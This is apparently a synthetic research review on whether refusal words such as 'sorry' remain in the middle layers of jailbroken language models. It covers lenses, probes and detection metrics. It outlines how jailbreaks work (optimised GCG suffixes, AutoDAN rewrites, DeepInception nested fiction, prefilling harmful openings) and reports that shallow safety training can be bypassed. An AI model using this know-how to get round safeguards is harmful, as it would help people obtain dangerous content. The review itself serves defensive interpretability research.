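# Refusal tokens in the middle layers of jailbroken language models

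## Refusals, jailbreaks and reading words from inside a model

Developers train chat assistants to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a harmful request it would refuse if asked plainly. The model turns its input into a reply through a stack of layers, and researchers have methods for translating the numbers in any one layer into words. When they apply these methods to a jailbroken model, a middle layer may still decode to "sorry" in the same run that produces the harmful answer, even though the user never sees a refusal.

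It is unclear how often refusal words such as "sorry" appear in the middle layers of a jailbroken model. Measuring this requires looking only at successful attacks, since many attacks fail and a "sorry" in the middle layers is unsurprising when the model ends up refusing. It is also unclear what the word means when it appears. The model may have been heading for a refusal until later layers overrode it, or the word may be a residue with no effect on the reply. A practical question is whether an operator can use the hidden word to detect attacks.

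Yang, Zhao and Li (2026), in *J-Anchor*, tracked refusal words such as "sorry" and "cannot" separately from harm words such as "illegal" and "dangerous" while open models processed the opening of a harmful answer written by an attacker. Both signals weakened, but by the end of the attacker's text only the refusal words had fallen to the level typical of harmless requests. It is therefore useful to distinguish refusal tokens, which open or carry a refusal, from harm tokens, which name danger or wrongdoing without refusing.

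Reading words from inside a model requires access to its internals, so most of the evidence comes from models with public weights. These models usually have about 3 to 14 billion parameters, and the findings may not carry over to the much larger commercial systems.

### From text to the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary; GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has 50,257 of them. The model replaces each token with a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through its layers. At every token position it keeps one running vector, the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the result as a sum:

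hₗ = h₀ + (Attn₁ + MLP₁) + … + (Attnₗ + MLPₗ)

Here h₀ is the token's starting vector and hₗ is the residual stream after layer l. The attention part of a layer (Attn) brings in information from earlier positions, never later ones, and a small feed-forward network (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position. Because layers add to the stream, what one layer writes stays there until a later layer cancels it.

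After the last layer the model turns the vector into a choice of token. The unembedding, a matrix W_U with one row per vocabulary token, gives each token a score called a logit, which is high when the vector points the same way as the token's row. The softmax function converts the logits z into probabilities that add up to one:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. It can always pick the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding, or sample at random according to the probabilities. This choice matters for safety because, even without an attacker, a refusal is only the most likely of several possible outcomes. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) took prompts that seven open models refused under greedy decoding and sampled ten answers to each at a high temperature, which flattens the probabilities.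 Depending on the model, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the prompts got at least one coherent answer that was not a refusal.

### The logit lens

The arithmetic that turns the last vector into words works on any vector of the same length. In 2020 a researcher writing as nostalgebraist tried it on the middle layers of GPT-2 and called it the logit lens:

softmax(W_U norm(hₗ))

where norm is the rescaling that the model applies to its final vector before unembedding. The result is a probability for every token in the vocabulary, as if the model had stopped at layer l. In GPT-2 the earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense, the middle layers gave sensible guesses at the next token, and the later layers refined them.

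A toy model with three tokens and two-dimensional vectors shows how the top token can be "Sorry" at a middle layer and "Sure" at the last. The model omits normalisation, and the rows of W_U are (1, 0) for "Sure", (0, 1) for "Sorry" and (0.2, 0.2) for "the". The residual stream is (1, 2) at the middle layer and (3, 1) at the last. Each token's logit is the dot product of its row and the residual stream, so the logit for "Sorry" at the middle layer is 0 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 2.

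| Token | Logit, middle layer | Probability | Logit, last layer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 1 | 23% | 3 | 80% |
| "Sorry" | 2 | 62% | 1 | 11% |
| "the" | 0.6 | 15% | 0.8 | 9% |

The later layers added (2, −1) to the state, which raised the logit of "Sure" and lowered that of "Sorry". But the probability of "Sorry" could have fallen even if its logit had stayed the same. If the later layers had added (2, 0), the final state would be (3, 2). "Sorry" would keep its logit of 2, but its probability would still drop from 62% to 24% because the logit of "Sure" had risen to 3. A falling probability across the layers therefore doesn't show whether the later layers erased the refusal or only outweighed it.

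The logit lens assumes that middle layers encode tokens in the same coordinates as the last layer, but a network need not do this. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) showed that the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions on the open models BLOOM and GPT Neo, and introduced the tuned lens, which applies a trained correction for each layer. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) adds that the logit lens is biased towards some tokens and unreliable in early layers. Yang and colleagues used a newer tool, the Jacobian lens from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), which first corrects a vector by its average effect on present and later outputs. Failing to find "sorry" with the logit lens is therefore weak evidence that the refusal is gone, since the model may encode it in coordinates that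 the lens does not read.

### Refusal training and the first few tokens

After a model has learned to predict ordinary text, developers train it to refuse by fine-tuning it on example answers that people wrote and then adjusting it towards the answers that raters prefer. The resulting refusals usually open with the same few words. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave two chat models 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma-7b-1.1-IT with "I am unable" in 96.7%. This regularity makes it useful to search the middle layers for a handful of words.

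Much of the models' safety also depends on the stock openings. Qi and colleagues took the base versions of the two models, which had no safety training, and forced their answers to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful answers, as judged by GPT-4, fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma-7B. Compliance rarely follows an apology in ordinary text, so a model that has learned this pattern can continue the refusal without any further concept of safety.

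Safety training appears to exploit the shortcut. When Qi and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of the trained and base models along harmful answers, the two differed strongly over the first few tokens and far less afterwards. They attribute this to the answers used in training. People who write example answers do not begin a harmful one and then refuse. When a model trains on its own answers, nearly all of them open with a refusal, so the training rarely includes a harmful continuation to penalise. An attacker who gets past the opening therefore avoids most of the training's effect. As the researchers supplied more of the first tokens of a harmful answer, the trained models' rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50%.

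Later training methods affect more of the answer. The staged training scheme in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly in total as standard preference training did, and 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and the 100th token. Results from the chat models of 2023 and 2024 may therefore overstate how completely a model trained this way complies after its first words. The openings are still predictable, though. Howard and colleagues, whose seven models include several from 2026, based their method on the fact that a few greedily decoded tokens typically show whether the model is refusing.

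### Attacks, and what counts as success

Four kinds of attack recur in the studies. The first appends an optimised suffix to the request, a string found by a search program that makes the model more likely to begin its reply by complying. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) is the standard example. The second, AutoDAN, automatically rewrites prompts into readable text that gets around refusals. The third, DeepInception, places the request inside nested fiction. In the fourth, prefilling, the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply and the model continues from there.

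The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts after which the model gives the harmful answer. Some studies measured it by searching the answers for phrases such as "I'm sorry". Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, found this very inaccurate, because a model may apologise and then comply after a "However". They had GPT-4 rate each answer from 1 to 10 and counted only a 10 as a success. Rachidy, Hmamouche and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Deflection*, also distrusted keywords and had Gemini-2.5-flash label each answer safe or unsafe. Yang and colleagues used a classifier from the HarmBench test suite and showed it only the text that the model had added after the prefilled opening. Because these methods differ so much, ASRs from different papers are hard to compare.

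Keyword scoring has a particular drawback for research on refusal tokens. It would count an answer that apologises and then complies as a failed attack, although such answers are the clearest examples of refusal words and harmful content occurring together.

Success also depends heavily on the model. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, prompts from GCG, AutoDAN and DeepInception had a combined attack success rate of 65.3% on Vicuna-7B and 4.7% on Llama-2-7B-Chat. For the Llama model, an average over all attack prompts would mostly reflect runs that ended in a refusal. The relevant averages here therefore cover only successful jailbreaks, meaning attack prompts after which the model gives the harmful answer.

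### Probes and patching

Unlike the logit lens, a linear probe can find information that doesn't line up with a token in the vocabulary. A linear probe is a classifier that researchers train on internal vectors to predict a label such as harmful or harmless. It multiplies the vector h by learned weights w, adds a constant b, and converts the result into a probability, σ(w·h + b). Howard and colleagues trained one to estimate, before the model had written any tokens, whether greedy decoding would end in a refusal.

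A probe's high accuracy shows that the information is in the vector but, as Barez and colleagues stress, not that the model uses it. The information may be left over from earlier processing, or the probe may have learned something that correlates with the label, such as a difference in vocabulary between the harmful and harmless examples. One safeguard is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its accuracy on the real labels reflects its capacity to fit noise.

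Base models can contain information about whether a request is harmful that has little effect on their behaviour. Zhou and colleagues trained simple classifiers at each layer to tell malicious requests from normal ones. Before the first layer, where the vector holds only the last token, the classifiers did hardly better than guessing, but a few layers later their accuracy exceeded 95%. They did about as well on base models as on chat models. Yet base models do not reliably refuse harmful requests. In Qi and colleagues' tests, the Llama-2-7B base model gave harmful answers to about two thirds of the instructions.

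To find out what a vector causes, researchers have to intervene, for example by activation patching, in which they copy an internal vector from one run into another and check whether the output changes. Zhou and colleagues used a version called Logit Grafting. While a model was processing a harmful request, they replaced its vector at the last position of layer 23 with the vector from a harmless request, such as one about editing photos, and did so only for the first output token. On harmful requests with no jailbreak, the attack success rate (ASR) rose from 11.4% to 78.8% for Vicuna-7B and from 0.2% to 23.6% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but only from 0% to 1.7% for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

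In some models, a single vector at one moment can strongly affect behavior. But copying the whole vector is a blunt test, because it carries over everything the vector holds about the harmless request, and any part of that may have caused the effect. Barez and colleagues describe a narrower variant that copies only the component identified by a probe. Researchers can also delete a component, such as the refusal direction, a direction in the residual stream whose removal suppresses refusals. If a deletion changes nothing, the component may still matter, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

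### Scoring a detector

A probe or a lens reading can serve as a detector that scores each request and flags those above a cut-off. The usual measure of its quality is the AUROC, the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless requests that the detector flags.

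Suppose two harmful requests score 0.9 and 0.6, and two harmless ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The harmful request scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a harmful and a harmless request, so the AUROC is 0.75. An operator who flags everything above 0.5 catches both harmful requests but also flags one of the two harmless ones, an FPR of 50%. Raising the cut-off to 0.8 lowers the FPR to zero but lets one harmful request through. The AUROC is the same at both cut-offs because it depends only on the ranking. A detector in use has to run at one cut-off, and an operator can't tell from a good AUROC alone how many harmless users that cut-off will affect.

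### Before the answer or during it

Each reading comes from one layer and one token position. Most studies use the last prompt position because the vector there determines the model's first output token. Zhou and colleagues read their models at this position, and Howard and colleagues used their probe there. A reading at this position cannot show whether a refusal signal fades or returns during the response, which may run to hundreds of tokens.

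*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that the tokens marking the start of the assistant's turn gave a much clearer reading of harmfulness than the words of the answer did, even when the researchers inserted those tokens again partway through an answer. A faint signal at an ordinary word in a harmful answer may therefore reflect where the reading was taken rather than a loss of the information.

When an attacker prefills the start of an answer, the added words come after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. No position receives information from later tokens, so the vector at the marker is the same as it would be without the attack. Finding "sorry" there doesn't show that the refusal survived the attack. Evidence about this attack has to come from positions inside the attacker's text or after it, which is where Yang and colleagues saw the refusal words fade.

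## When a refusal token counts as present in a middle layer

A lens gives every token in the vocabulary a score at every layer and position, so "sorry" has a score even when a model is answering a question about gardening. Researchers therefore need a cut-off to decide whether a refusal word counts as present, and they can set one in at least four ways. They can require a refusal word to rank first, or accept one anywhere among the k highest-ranked tokens. They can also require the highest logit of any refusal word to exceed the highest logit of any compliance word, such as "Sure". Or they can compare the total probability of the words on a refusal list with that of the words on a compliance list.

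These criteria can disagree about a single vector. Suppose a vocabulary has only six tokens, and the lens gives these scores at one layer and position:

| Token | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| "I" | 4.0 | 49% |
| "Sure" | 3.0 | 18% |
| "sorry" | 2.5 | 11% |
| "cannot" | 2.4 | 10% |
| "unable" | 2.3 | 9% |
| "Here" | 1.2 | 3% |

"I" ranks first, so by the strictest criterion no refusal word is present. Under the top-k criterion, "sorry" is present if k = 3 but not if k = 2. The margin is 2.5 − 3.0 = −0.5, which counts as absent. But the three refusal words have a combined probability of 30%, against 21% for "Sure" and "Here", so refusal is present by the summed score. If "cannot" and "unable" are removed from the list of refusal words, their total falls to 11% and refusal counts as absent.

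A refusal word's rank is its position in the whole vocabulary, while the margin compares it only with compliance words. If a chemistry prompt fills the top ranks with chemical terms, "sorry" and "Sure" may both fall outside the top k while the margin still favours refusal.

Published work uses several cut-offs, sometimes within one paper. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic counted a concept as present in one experiment only if it ranked first at some layer and position, but in another they accepted the top ten. *Silent Dissent* (2026), which examined whether models that give in to a majority still represent the premise they started from, used the top 100. In vocabularies of 128,256 to 262,144 tokens, that is only the top 0.04% to 0.08%.

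A search over many layers and positions will turn up some refusal words by chance. With a list of 20 refusal words, a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and a top-k cutoff of k = 100, the average reading would contain 20 × 100 / 150,000 = 0.013 refusal words if ranks were random. A model with 28 layers and a prompt of 200 tokens gives 5,600 readings, which would contain about 75 refusal words in total. Real ranks aren't random, because lenses are biased towards some tokens, so the true number could be much higher or lower.

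### Which words go on the list

The token "I" is a problem for any list of refusal tokens. In one of the tests by Howard and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 91 harmful requests, and 87 of those refusals began "I'm sorry, but I". A typical refusal therefore starts with the token "I", but so does "I can help". Including "I" in the list leads to false detections of refusal in many harmless answers, while omitting it leaves out the token that the model is about to produce at the last prompt position.

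"Can" is also ambiguous, because it appears in both refusals and offers of help. Howard and colleagues tracked it as the first token of a refusal clause because the tokeniser splits "can't" into "can" and a remainder. A few answers contain both an offer and a refusal. Among 8,512 refusals from seven models, 31 opened as if the model were complying and declined later, for example by offering help with creative writing before refusing to produce fake reviews.

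*Silent Dissent* deals with a similar problem by deleting any token that two competing answers share. For refusals, this rule would remove "I" and "can" and keep "sorry" and "cannot". The shorter list is cleaner but misses refusals with unusual wording. When Howard and colleagues sampled Qwen2.5's answers to harmful prompts, 75.8% of the refusals matched a stock opening at a temperature of 1, but only 51.1% at a temperature of 2. Some of the others said only that the act was illegal and unethical. Adding "illegal" to the list would catch those but also mix harm tokens with refusal tokens, and the two behaved differently in prefilling experiments by Yang and colleagues.

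A list of refusal tokens may also need to cover more than one language. *JLence*, one person's reconstruction of the Jacobian lens on small open models, found the Chinese word for Paris in the late layers of a model processing an English prompt. An English-only list could miss an apology that a Qwen model encodes in Chinese.

### How late "sorry" appears in an ordinary refusal

Howard and colleagues traced refusal words through Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose 28 layers they number from 0 to 27. They took 17 refusals that the model wrote in response to harmful requests without a jailbreak. They used the logit lens to find the rank in each layer of "sorry" and, later in the response, of the first token of the refusal clause ("cannot", or the opening pieces of "can't" and "don't"), each at the position where the model produced it.

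| After layer | "sorry" ranks first | First token of refusal clause ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0 of 17 | 0 of 17 |
| 22 | 14 of 17 | 10 of 17 |
| 27 (last) | 17 of 17 | 15 of 17 |

"Sorry" never ranked first before layer 22, and by layer 23 it ranked first in all 17 cases. The first token of the refusal clause was less consistent, first reaching the top rank between layers 19 and 27 in nine of the ten plotted cases.

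Even when a model is about to apologise, an apology token may not rank first until about four fifths of the way through the network. A researcher who read a jailbroken model at layer 14 and counted only top-ranked tokens would probably find no refusal tokens, but would probably find none in ordinary refusals either. A low count in a jailbroken model therefore means little unless it is compared with the count for ordinary refusals at the same layer.

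Fixing the layer in advance prevents researchers from picking whichever layer gives the result they want, but it doesn't ensure that the layer suits the lens. *U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, took its readings at two thirds of the depth of every model, which would be layer 18 or 19 in a 28-layer model. Howard and colleagues used the logit lens and counted a token as present only if it ranked first. They found no "sorry" at that depth in any of the 17 refusals. *U-Space* used the Jacobian lens, for which that depth may be a better choice.

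The position of the reading also limits the result. The researchers took the reading for "sorry" after the model had already written "I'm", which makes an apology more likely in almost any text. The trace therefore doesn't show in which layer "sorry" would rank first at the last prompt position, or whether it would rank first there at all. The refusal itself is predictable at that position, where the researchers' linear probes reached an AUROC of 0.992 to 0.996 across the seven models. The model can evidently hold the information that it will refuse before any refusal word ranks first, and Howard and colleagues caution that their trace does not locate the decision to refuse.

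### How the Jacobian lens works

The Jacobian lens (J-lens) corrects for the difference in coordinates between a middle layer and the last one, which the logit lens ignores.

A small change to the residual stream at layer l and position t passes through the later layers and slightly shifts the final vectors at position t and every later position t′. For very small changes, the shift is proportional to the change, and a matrix called the Jacobian relates the two. Its entry in row i and column j is how much number i of the final vector changes per unit change in number j of the layer's vector.

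This matrix differs from prompt to prompt because the network is nonlinear. Gurnee and colleagues therefore averaged it over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, drawn from text similar to a model's training data, and over all pairs of an earlier and an equal or later position:

Jₗ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂hₗ,t ], over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

The result is one square matrix per layer. To read a vector, the lens multiplies it by this matrix and then applies the usual last steps:

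softmax(W_U norm(Jₗ hₗ))

If Jₗ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, this is exactly the logit lens.

A two-number example shows the effect of the correction. Let the unembedding row for "Sure" be (1, 0), the row for "Sorry" be (0, 1), and the middle-layer vector be (2, 1). Ignoring normalisation, the logit lens gives "Sure" a logit of 2 and "Sorry" a logit of 1. Now suppose that the later layers, on average, swap the vector's two numbers. The J-lens applies this swap first, obtains (1, 2), and ranks "Sorry" above "Sure".

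*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) expresses the logit of a single word as the inner product of the layer's vector and a direction specific to that word, divided by a scale factor from the normalisation. The scale factor is the same for every word in a given reading, so it changes the gaps between logits but not their order. Ranks are therefore safer than logit margins for comparing prompts or layers.

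The J-lens averages over many passages to measure what a vector generally promotes, as distinct from how a model uses it in one context. On one prompt, a vector might raise the probability of "sorry" only because of the prompt's wording, but the average keeps the effects that recur across contexts. If the J-lens ranks "sorry" first in a jailbroken run, vectors of this kind tend to make an apology more likely in ordinary text. The later layers may still have used the vector differently in this run, and an attack may work by making them do so.

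Averaging over later positions matters for refusals because "sorry" is usually the third token of the answer. At the last prompt position, the logit lens approximates a prediction of the first token, "I", whereas the J-lens can also detect the apology that follows.

*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) explains mathematically why the averaged Jacobian comes close to the best possible linear readout, and attributes the deviations to nonlinearity in the network and to activations that are not normally distributed. The averaged Jacobian may be a worse approximation for optimised attack suffixes, because they look nothing like the passages used for the averaging, though this is inferred rather than measured. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* tries to reduce the error by sorting each layer's activations into eight clusters, averaging the Jacobian within each cluster and combining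 the eight matrices with learned weights.

### What the Jacobian lens cannot read

In roughly the first third of a model's layers, the J-lens gives mostly noise, and Gurnee and colleagues do not know why. These layers may hold nothing that corresponds to a word the model could say, or they may hold such content in a form that the averaged matrix fails to translate. Finding no "sorry" there is therefore uninformative. In the last few layers, the reading becomes a prediction of the next token, so a refusal word there adds little to what the output already shows. The informative readings come from the middle and later layers in between, which run from about 38% to 92% of the depth in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model the team studied most.

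The lens is also limited to concepts that have their own token. "Prompt injection" shows up as "prompt" and "injection", which the reader has to combine. "Sorry" is a single token in the Qwen model above, but "I won't help with this" isn't, and an abstract disposition to refuse might not map onto any one token. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* is about extending the method to longer expressions.

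A list of top tokens doesn't show how the tokens relate to each other. "Sorry" and "bomb" in the same list could mean that the model is about to refuse, or that a character in the user's story is apologising.

"J-lens" can also refer to different lenses. *Silent Dissent* used ready-made ones from Neuronpedia, a website for research on model internals, but the lens for the Gemma model came from the base version. The researchers fitted a new one on the instruction-tuned version and kept the other as a secondary check. A base-model lens is a particular concern for refusals because safety training happens afterwards and may change how the later layers use a vector. Some variants of the J-lens also calculate the gradients differently. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a public collection, contains matched pairs of the standard lens and one such variant for eight models.

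### Three lenses on the same run

Researchers train the tuned lens's correction for each layer by adjusting a matrix and a constant vector until the reading there matches the model's final output as closely as possible. This makes the tuned lens the best of the three at predicting the model's output, but it may also make it the worst at finding something that the model computes but does not output.

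Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts in which the model had to work out an unstated intermediate word. They checked how often that word appeared among the top k tokens at any layer, for a range of k. The J-lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two sets, including the two-step factual questions, and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens came last, and on two sets it recovered almost none of the intermediate words. In one two-step example, the answer was "red" and the intermediate word was "Mars". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the depth onwards, and "Mars" appeared at lower ranks in some layers.

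In a successful jailbreak, the model complies, but its middle layers may still represent a refusal that it never outputs. A tuned lens would tend to show the compliance early and rank the refusal lower if later layers override it. A study that used only the tuned lens and counted a refusal token as present only when it ranked first could easily conclude that the refusal was never there.

The logit lens is less biased in this way, and Gurnee and colleagues found it very useful in practice. Its results increasingly matched those of the J-lens from about 62% of the way through the model. Layers 22 and 23 of Qwen2.5 are well past that point, so the J-lens would probably also find "sorry" there, and it might find it earlier too.

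### Independent tests of the Jacobian lens

*JLence* gives a reason to expect this. It used a prompt asking for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands and recorded the rank of "Paris" in each layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the J-lens ranked "Paris" between 11th and 61st by layers 8 to 10. The logit lens ranked it between about 50,000th and 120,000th in the middle layers, and its readings were noise until around layer 22. Howard and colleagues, who also used the logit lens on this model, found that "sorry" took the lead at almost the same depth. So "sorry" may appear late partly because the logit lens is unreadable in this model's earlier layers. That can't be the whole explanation, because some other refusal words took the lead from layer 19. *JLence* also reports only one prompt of this kind.

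*JLence* reproduced five of the six findings it tested across two Qwen and two Gemma models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. It did not reproduce the finding that interventions are selective. Anthropic's researchers could disrupt reasoning by removing or swapping J-lens directions while leaving routine text production mostly intact. In the smaller models, these interventions affected both, and removing a random set of directions often did as much damage. This failure concerns interventions rather than readings, but it means that a word the J-lens can read in a 7-billion-parameter model is weaker evidence of a specific role than it would be in Claude.

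*J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, ran a similar test on a 34-layer Gemma model with 4 billion parameters. Its prompt mentioned the animal that spins webs. The J-lens showed "spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it first from layer 22 to layer 24, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26.

Anthropic invited outside commentaries from Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, and from Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind. Nanda's commentary, *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, replicates some of the findings and describes building a lens for Qwen 3.6 27B from only 25 prompts. He expects the method to miss some concepts and produce false positives, and he recommends it more for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them.

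In an informal replication on GPT-2, by contrast, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at recovering the model's own next token in all 11 layers tested on the small version and in 22 of 23 on the medium one. Gurnee and colleagues had also found the J-lens to be the worst of the three at predicting the next token, which it isn't built to do, so this result is less damaging than it looks. But the J-lens also did worse at predicting the five tokens after that one, which is closer to its purpose. The two models are tiny, at 124 and 355 million parameters, and the logit lens is known to work unusually well on GPT-2.

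Model size may explain much of the disagreement. The J-lens did worse on GPT-2. In *JLence*, the logit lens matched or beat the J-lens in the middle layers of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but the J-lens did better in the 7-billion-parameter model. At layer 19 of the larger model, the J-lens's top token matched the model's eventual choice 10.7% of the time, compared with 2.7% for the logit lens. Most jailbreak studies use models with at least 7 billion parameters, where the J-lens seems to work better.

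In the Paris and spider tests, researchers can work out which intermediate word the model needs and check whether the lens finds it. Nobody knows in advance whether a jailbroken model represents a refusal, so researchers cannot count how often the lens misses one.

### A minimum standard

There is no ground truth for whether a refusal word is present, so a claim that it is has to rest on comparisons. *Silent Dissent* provides a method to follow. It fixed the band of layers before the experiment, read only the last prompt position, and used a fixed rule for which token stands for a word. It measured how often the word of interest was in the top 100 and subtracted the same measurement for a control word.

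For refusals, the natural control is the same word list on harmless requests, which should be placed inside the same attack text. Some jailbreak prompts forbid the model to apologise or refuse, and that instruction could by itself put "sorry" in the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues told models to ignore a concept while copying an unrelated sentence, the concept appeared in the J-lens more often than with no instruction. Merely mentioning the concept could have almost as much effect as asking the model to concentrate on it.

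At a minimum, a study should fix its word list and cut-off before looking at the results, leave out tokens such as "I" that also open compliant answers, and report the same measurement on harmless requests. It should also state the layers, the token position, the lens, and the model version used to fit the lens. Ordinary refusals are a useful second reference. Suppose a refusal word is in the top 100 in 40% of successful jailbreaks. If the figure is 35% for harmless requests in the same attack text and 85% for plain refusals, the jailbroken runs retain only a tenth of the difference between the two, (40 − 35) / (85 − 35). If the figures are instead 2% for harmless requests and 45% for plain refusals, the jailbroken runs retain about 88% of the difference.

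## Whether refusal tokens survive a jailbreak that succeeds

No published study appears to report all the figures needed for this comparison, but a few come close. Together they suggest that whether refusal words survive depends on the attack. Some successful jailbreaks leave no refusal words in the middle layers, while others leave both refusal and compliance words there. Under some attacks, refusal words last to the final layer, apparently because the model opens with an apology and then complies.

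### Three versions of the claim

The claim that refusal words survive jailbreaks has three versions. The weakest is that refusal words appear in the middle layers when a model processes attack prompts, whether or not the attacks work. A stronger version counts only successful jailbreaks. The strongest also requires refusal words to be more common in successful jailbreaks than on harmless prompts, since otherwise the words may have nothing to do with the harmful request.

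An average over all attack prompts can show that refusal tokens appear during attacks, but not whether they appear when the attack succeeds. Suppose an attack succeeds in 70% of runs, and a refusal word ranks in the top five in 30% of all runs. If every failed run has such a word, the failed runs account for the whole 30% and no successful run has one. If only half of the failed runs do, they account for 15 percentage points and the other 15 come from successful runs, so about a fifth of the successful runs (15 / 70) have a refusal word in the top five.

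The word readings by Zhou and colleagues are averages of this kind. In *JailbreakLens*, He, Xu and colleagues (2024) used prompts they had confirmed as successful, so their readings are relevant to the stronger version. The strongest version has the least evidence. Yang and colleagues compared the refusal signal under prefilling with a harmless baseline, but they measured directions built from refusal words and did not count how often those words ranked near the top.

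### What the middle layers decode to under attack

The readings by Zhou and colleagues date from June 2024 and cover models that are now old, from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Vicuna, Mistral and Falcon families. The researchers used the logit lens to find the highest-ranked tokens in each layer at the last prompt position. The first few layers gave meaningless tokens. In about layers 16 to 24 of Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers, harmless requests produced words such as "glad" and harmful ones produced words such as "sorry" and "unsafe". The later layers turned these into the usual opening of an answer or a refusal.

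Base models showed no such split. The Llama-2-7B base model produced the same formatting words, such as "answer", for both kinds of request. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models learn to recognise harmful requests before safety training, and that safety training then links this recognition to negative words in the middle layers.

Zhou and colleagues' category of negative words includes more than refusal tokens, so a negative word in their heatmaps is not always a sign of refusal. The 23 words they list include "sorry", "cannot" and "unable", but also harm tokens such as "illegal", "dangerous" and "fake". They class the ambiguous "I" as neutral. They sorted the tokens by hand and say they may have missed some in languages other than English and Chinese.

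The researchers used jailbreak prompts from GCG, AutoDAN and DeepInception. With these prompts, the middle layers of Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 gave a mixture of negative and compliant words, while in Vicuna-7B compliant words such as "Sure" and "Step" became dominant. The Llama chat models resisted better, and where an attack disturbed the middle layers only slightly, refusal words became dominant again in the later layers.

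The researchers do not separate these readings by whether the jailbreak succeeded. About 73% of the jailbreak prompts succeeded on the Mistral model, so the failed attempts could have supplied many of the refusal words in its mixture. The Vicuna result is harder to explain this way, because compliant words dominated even though roughly a third of the attempts on that model failed, which should have added refusal words. That result counts against the simple account that the refusal stays intact in the middle layers and only the last few layers override it.

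Zhou and colleagues are somewhat inconsistent about what a successful attack requires. They write that a model produces harmful content only when positive words completely dominate the middle layers, but also that a mixed state like the one in Mistral may be unsafe. The second statement fits the later evidence better, because He and colleagues found a mixture of both kinds of word during a successful attack.

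### Whether harm stays recognisable

Zhou and colleagues could still classify jailbreak prompts from the early layers, even though the refusal words weakened in later ones. They trained classifiers to sort inputs into harmless requests, plain harmful requests and jailbreaks, and by layer 5 accuracy was at least 97% on all ten models. They infer that the early layers still detect harm, but that jailbreaks break the link between this detection and the refusal words.

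The classifiers may have learned something other than harm. Because jailbreaks formed a group of their own, a classifier could succeed by recognising the form of an attack, such as a garbled suffix or a nested story. Some of the accuracy on harmful requests may also reflect who wrote the prompts, since the harmful ones came from public test sets, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the harmless ones. When Zhou and colleagues trained classifiers to tell GPT-4's harmless prompts from Claude's, average accuracy across the layers was about 94% to 97%, although the topics were very similar. Overfitting is less likely, since accuracy on randomly shuffled labels was close to 50% for most models and averaged at most 67%.

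He et al. found nearly the opposite in the early layers. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same subject, such as stealing personal information and protecting it. They trained probes on these pairs alone, then applied the probes to successful jailbreaks. In roughly the first ten layers, the probes classified most of them as safe.

The two findings are compatible because a jailbreak can be easy to distinguish from both harmful and harmless plain requests and still fall on the harmless side of a boundary drawn between them. The probes by He and colleagues are also least reliable in the early layers, since on Llama-2-7B their accuracy on plain requests approached 99% only around layer 10. In the deeper layers, the probes eventually classified AutoDAN and PAIR prompts as harmful, but they classified DeepInception prompts as safe in every layer.

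### Top-K Intermediate Consistency

To compare whole models, Zhou and colleagues measured how similar the decoded words are from one prompt to the next. They call the measure Top-K Intermediate Consistency. For each of N prompts, they take the k highest-ranked tokens at layer l. They then find the k tokens that occur in the most prompts and average their frequencies:

Cₗ = (1/k) Σ fₗ(t)/N, summed over the k most frequent tokens t

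where fₗ(t) is the number of prompts that have token t in their top k. Suppose there are four prompts and k = 2. The top two tokens are "sorry" and "cannot" for two of the prompts, "sorry" and "not" for another, and "sorry" and "illegal" for the last. "Sorry" occurs in all four and "cannot" in two, so the consistency is (4/4 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.75.

The formula does not depend on what the tokens mean. If "Sure" replaced "sorry" and "Step" replaced "cannot" throughout the example, the consistency would still be 0.75. A high value is a sign of refusal only if a researcher has also checked that the tokens express refusal.

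Zhou and colleagues calculated the measure with k = 5 on plain harmful requests and averaged it over eight middle layers. Across seven chat models, its correlation with the attack success rate (ASR) was −0.516 for plain harmful requests and −0.810 for jailbreaks, so models with more uniform middle layers tended to be harder to attack.

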